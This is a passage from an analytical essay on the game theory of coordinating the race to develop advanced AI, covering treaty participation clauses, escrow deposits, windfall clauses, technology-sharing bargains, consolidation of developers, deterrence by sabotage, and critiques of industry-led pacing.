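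Such a clause can lead even two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma to sign. With risks of 10% and 20%, a state gets 0.8 by racing alone and 0.5 from joint restraint. If the treaty needs both signatures, a state that refuses to sign can't race alone, because its rival is free to race as well. It therefore gets 0.2 by refusing, compared with 0.5 by signing. Once the treaty is in force, however, a state can again get 0.8 by cheating, so the clause leaves the problem of compliance unsolved.

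A treaty alone also cannot restrain a capable actor that prefers to race. Suppose a leading state would win a joint race 70% of the time and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Its expected payoff from racing is 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.53, slightly more than the 0.5 it expects from joint restraint. If the treaty needs every signature, this state's refusal keeps it from taking effect. If the treaty takes effect without the state, the members hold back, but the level of risk depends on the outsider. To change the leader's decision, a penalty for staying out, such as the trade restrictions of the Montreal Protocol, would have to lower its payoff from racing by more than 0.03.

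In a single-defector model, it is hard to choose how many signatures a treaty should need to take effect. A treaty that needs only a few may take effect without protecting anyone, but requiring every actor to sign lets any of them block it, including those who wrongly judge it harmful.

### Making the winner pay

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes a financial penalty for unsafe deployment. A developer would put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deployment, and would lose it if the system went into use without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply before any disaster because there might be no court left to collect it afterward.

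Call the deposit F. A state then prefers to lead once the prize exceeds

[I + (1 − π)F]/π,

where I is the cost of deployment and π the probability that the system is safe. In the earlier example, with I = 1, π = 50% and a catastrophe that costs each state 10, the threshold was 2. A deposit of 2 raises it to 4, and a deposit of 20 raises it to 22. At 22, the prize is just large enough to cover the expected harm to both states. Tan calls this the double liability rule, because the deposit is twice what a catastrophe costs each state. The calculation leaves out harm to the rest of the world.

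The formula also assumes that a developer loses the deposit only if its system proves unsafe. Under the rule Tan describes, a developer that deploys without a certificate loses the deposit even if nothing goes wrong, so a deposit of 10 is enough to raise the threshold to 22.

Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and considers the scheme most useful for severe accidents that the world would survive. Smaller deposits still help, but a developer that expects total dominance might be willing to lose its deposit. Someone also has to enforce the rule. A government can require a deposit from a company, but two great powers could be held to the rule only by another agreement between them.

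### Sharing the winnings

Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Tan's model treats this as a share S of the prize that goes to the loser. A state then prefers to lead only if the prize exceeds I/[π(1 − 2S)]. The loser must receive about 45% of the prize to raise this threshold to the same value of 22. If the harm to each state from a catastrophe is 100 instead of 10, the prize must be 202 to cover the expected harm to both states, and the loser's share must be 49.5% to raise the threshold that far.

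A large enough share removes states' reason to deploy at a loss, whereas the deposit raises the prize at which they do so. At a prize of 22, each state expects zero under the sharing rule and −5 under the deposit rule. Under the deposit rule, a state would still deploy for any larger prize because following is no better.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the money goes to good causes instead of the loser. The paper adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which a leader with a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e. If firms pledge a share τ of the prize, they behave as if their enmity e were multiplied by

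(1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

where d measures how much they dislike the donation, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). For e = 1, d = 0.4 and a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Share pledged | Leader's safety level | Leader's payoff | Payoff of each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Everyone gains, including the firm that gives away most of its prize, because a safe system is much more likely to deliver a prize. A leader that is far ahead has less reason to sign. With a lead of 0.9, it would choose a safety level of 0.9 without signing and get 0.9, which is more than 0.68. The paper nevertheless finds that firms rarely want to withdraw after they learn each other's capabilities.

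The pledge binds a firm only if all its competitors have signed, like a treaty with a participation clause. The winner might not pay, since a firm with transformative AI could be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize. That is reasonable for profits but less so for military dominance, which a state cannot easily share with the rival it has defeated.

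### Sharing technology with a laggard

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing the dangerous technology. Their example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed states help others with civilian nuclear power in return for a promise not to build weapons. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and nine have, though alliances also account for some of the others' restraint.

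Paying a laggard to stop racing works less well than sharing technology with it. A laggard that receives a single payment can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

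Whether such a deal is possible depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When small advances in AI bring little immediate benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to accept a deal if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances and final victory are both valuable, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to bargain. Under some conditions, a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager also find that these deals can hold even when monitoring is imperfect.

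The bargain in Gan's model works by keeping the laggard able to race, which also leaves it able to cheat quickly. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. In a single-defector model, shared technology may also bring another actor up to the danger threshold. The safest things to share are therefore those that add little to general capability, such as finished medical or industrial applications, but a laggard may want more in exchange for giving up the race.

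### Changing who can cause a catastrophe

Another approach is to reduce the number of actors that need to hold back. If ten developers each carry an independent 2% risk and mergers turn them into five with the same 2% each, the joint risk falls from 18.3% to 9.6%. The models differ on whether fewer rivals would also be more careful, and in Polborn's model two developers may be worse than ten. Merging all the developers into a single project would end the race but leave nobody outside the project able to check it.

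Limits on computing power can keep more actors from reaching the danger threshold, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, these limits can make a concentrated industry more dangerous.

In a weakest-link model, safer actors do better to help the least safe one than to take more care themselves, which would leave the risk unchanged. Richer countries similarly pay for vaccination in poorer ones during campaigns to eradicate a disease, because one remaining outbreak can spread the disease everywhere again.

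The comparison with disease is limited, though, because a poor country usually wants to eliminate the disease but lacks the means, whereas a reckless developer may have the means to be safe but prefer speed. Free safety tools help developers that want to be safe but lack the means. A reckless developer may use the tools to go faster at the same risk, so help for it would need conditions attached.

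### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang outlined a harsher way to sustain cooperation. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the United States and China would hold back because each could sabotage or destroy the other's data centres.

The two-by-two game shows the appeal of punishing a secret race with sabotage. With risks of 10% and 20%, racing alone is worth 0.8 and joint restraint is worth 0.5. If the rival responds to a secret race only by racing too, the cheat still gets 0.2, so the chance of timely detection must be at least 50% to remove the incentive to cheat. If sabotage leaves the cheat with 0, a 37.5% chance is enough. Sabotage also punishes the cheat without requiring anyone to run a dangerous race.

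But a state has to be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose successful sabotage restores the attacker's payoff to 0.5, while a war would be as bad as the catastrophe, at −1. The attacker could instead join the race for a payoff of 0.2. Sabotage is the better choice only if the chance of war is below 20%, and above that the rival can ignore the threat.

States would also have to detect the projects they want to deter. They cannot strike a well-hidden site, and sabotage cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. If no one knows which advance would be decisive, a nervous state may strike early, perhaps at a rival that has broken no agreement. The threat of sabotage is therefore most useful against large, visible projects, which are also easier for inspectors to monitor.

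### What coordination could cost

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would benefit established companies such as Anthropic, because new firms could not afford to comply with the rules. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent, noting that Anthropic is to pay one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that depends on a company's money may be lenient, and a good report will not reassure rivals who suspect this.

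Critics' complaint about incumbents' profits has some basis in the models. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms with higher margins stop sooner because they have more to lose, so those profits can also make restraint last. But profit does not guarantee safety, since Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which two firms cooperate by taking turns at risky development. An agreement that fixed prices or kept out safe competitors would do the harm of a cartel without lowering the risk.

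Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself, especially guided by the company currently in the lead. If that company set the speed limit, it could preserve its own lead. Public regulators would make it harder for a company to do this, but a single international project could concentrate even more power in governments.

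People could also die because of a delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If advanced AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks a pause would achieve less than that has good reason to oppose it.

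If only the careful developers hold back, this may achieve nothing or make matters worse. In Gan's simulations, a national cap on monthly risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because a racing follower can catch up when systems are most capable. A slowdown that rivals can see and the leader can reverse is less of a gamble, because in Fudenberg and Koh's example the leader loses little even if the rival keeps racing.
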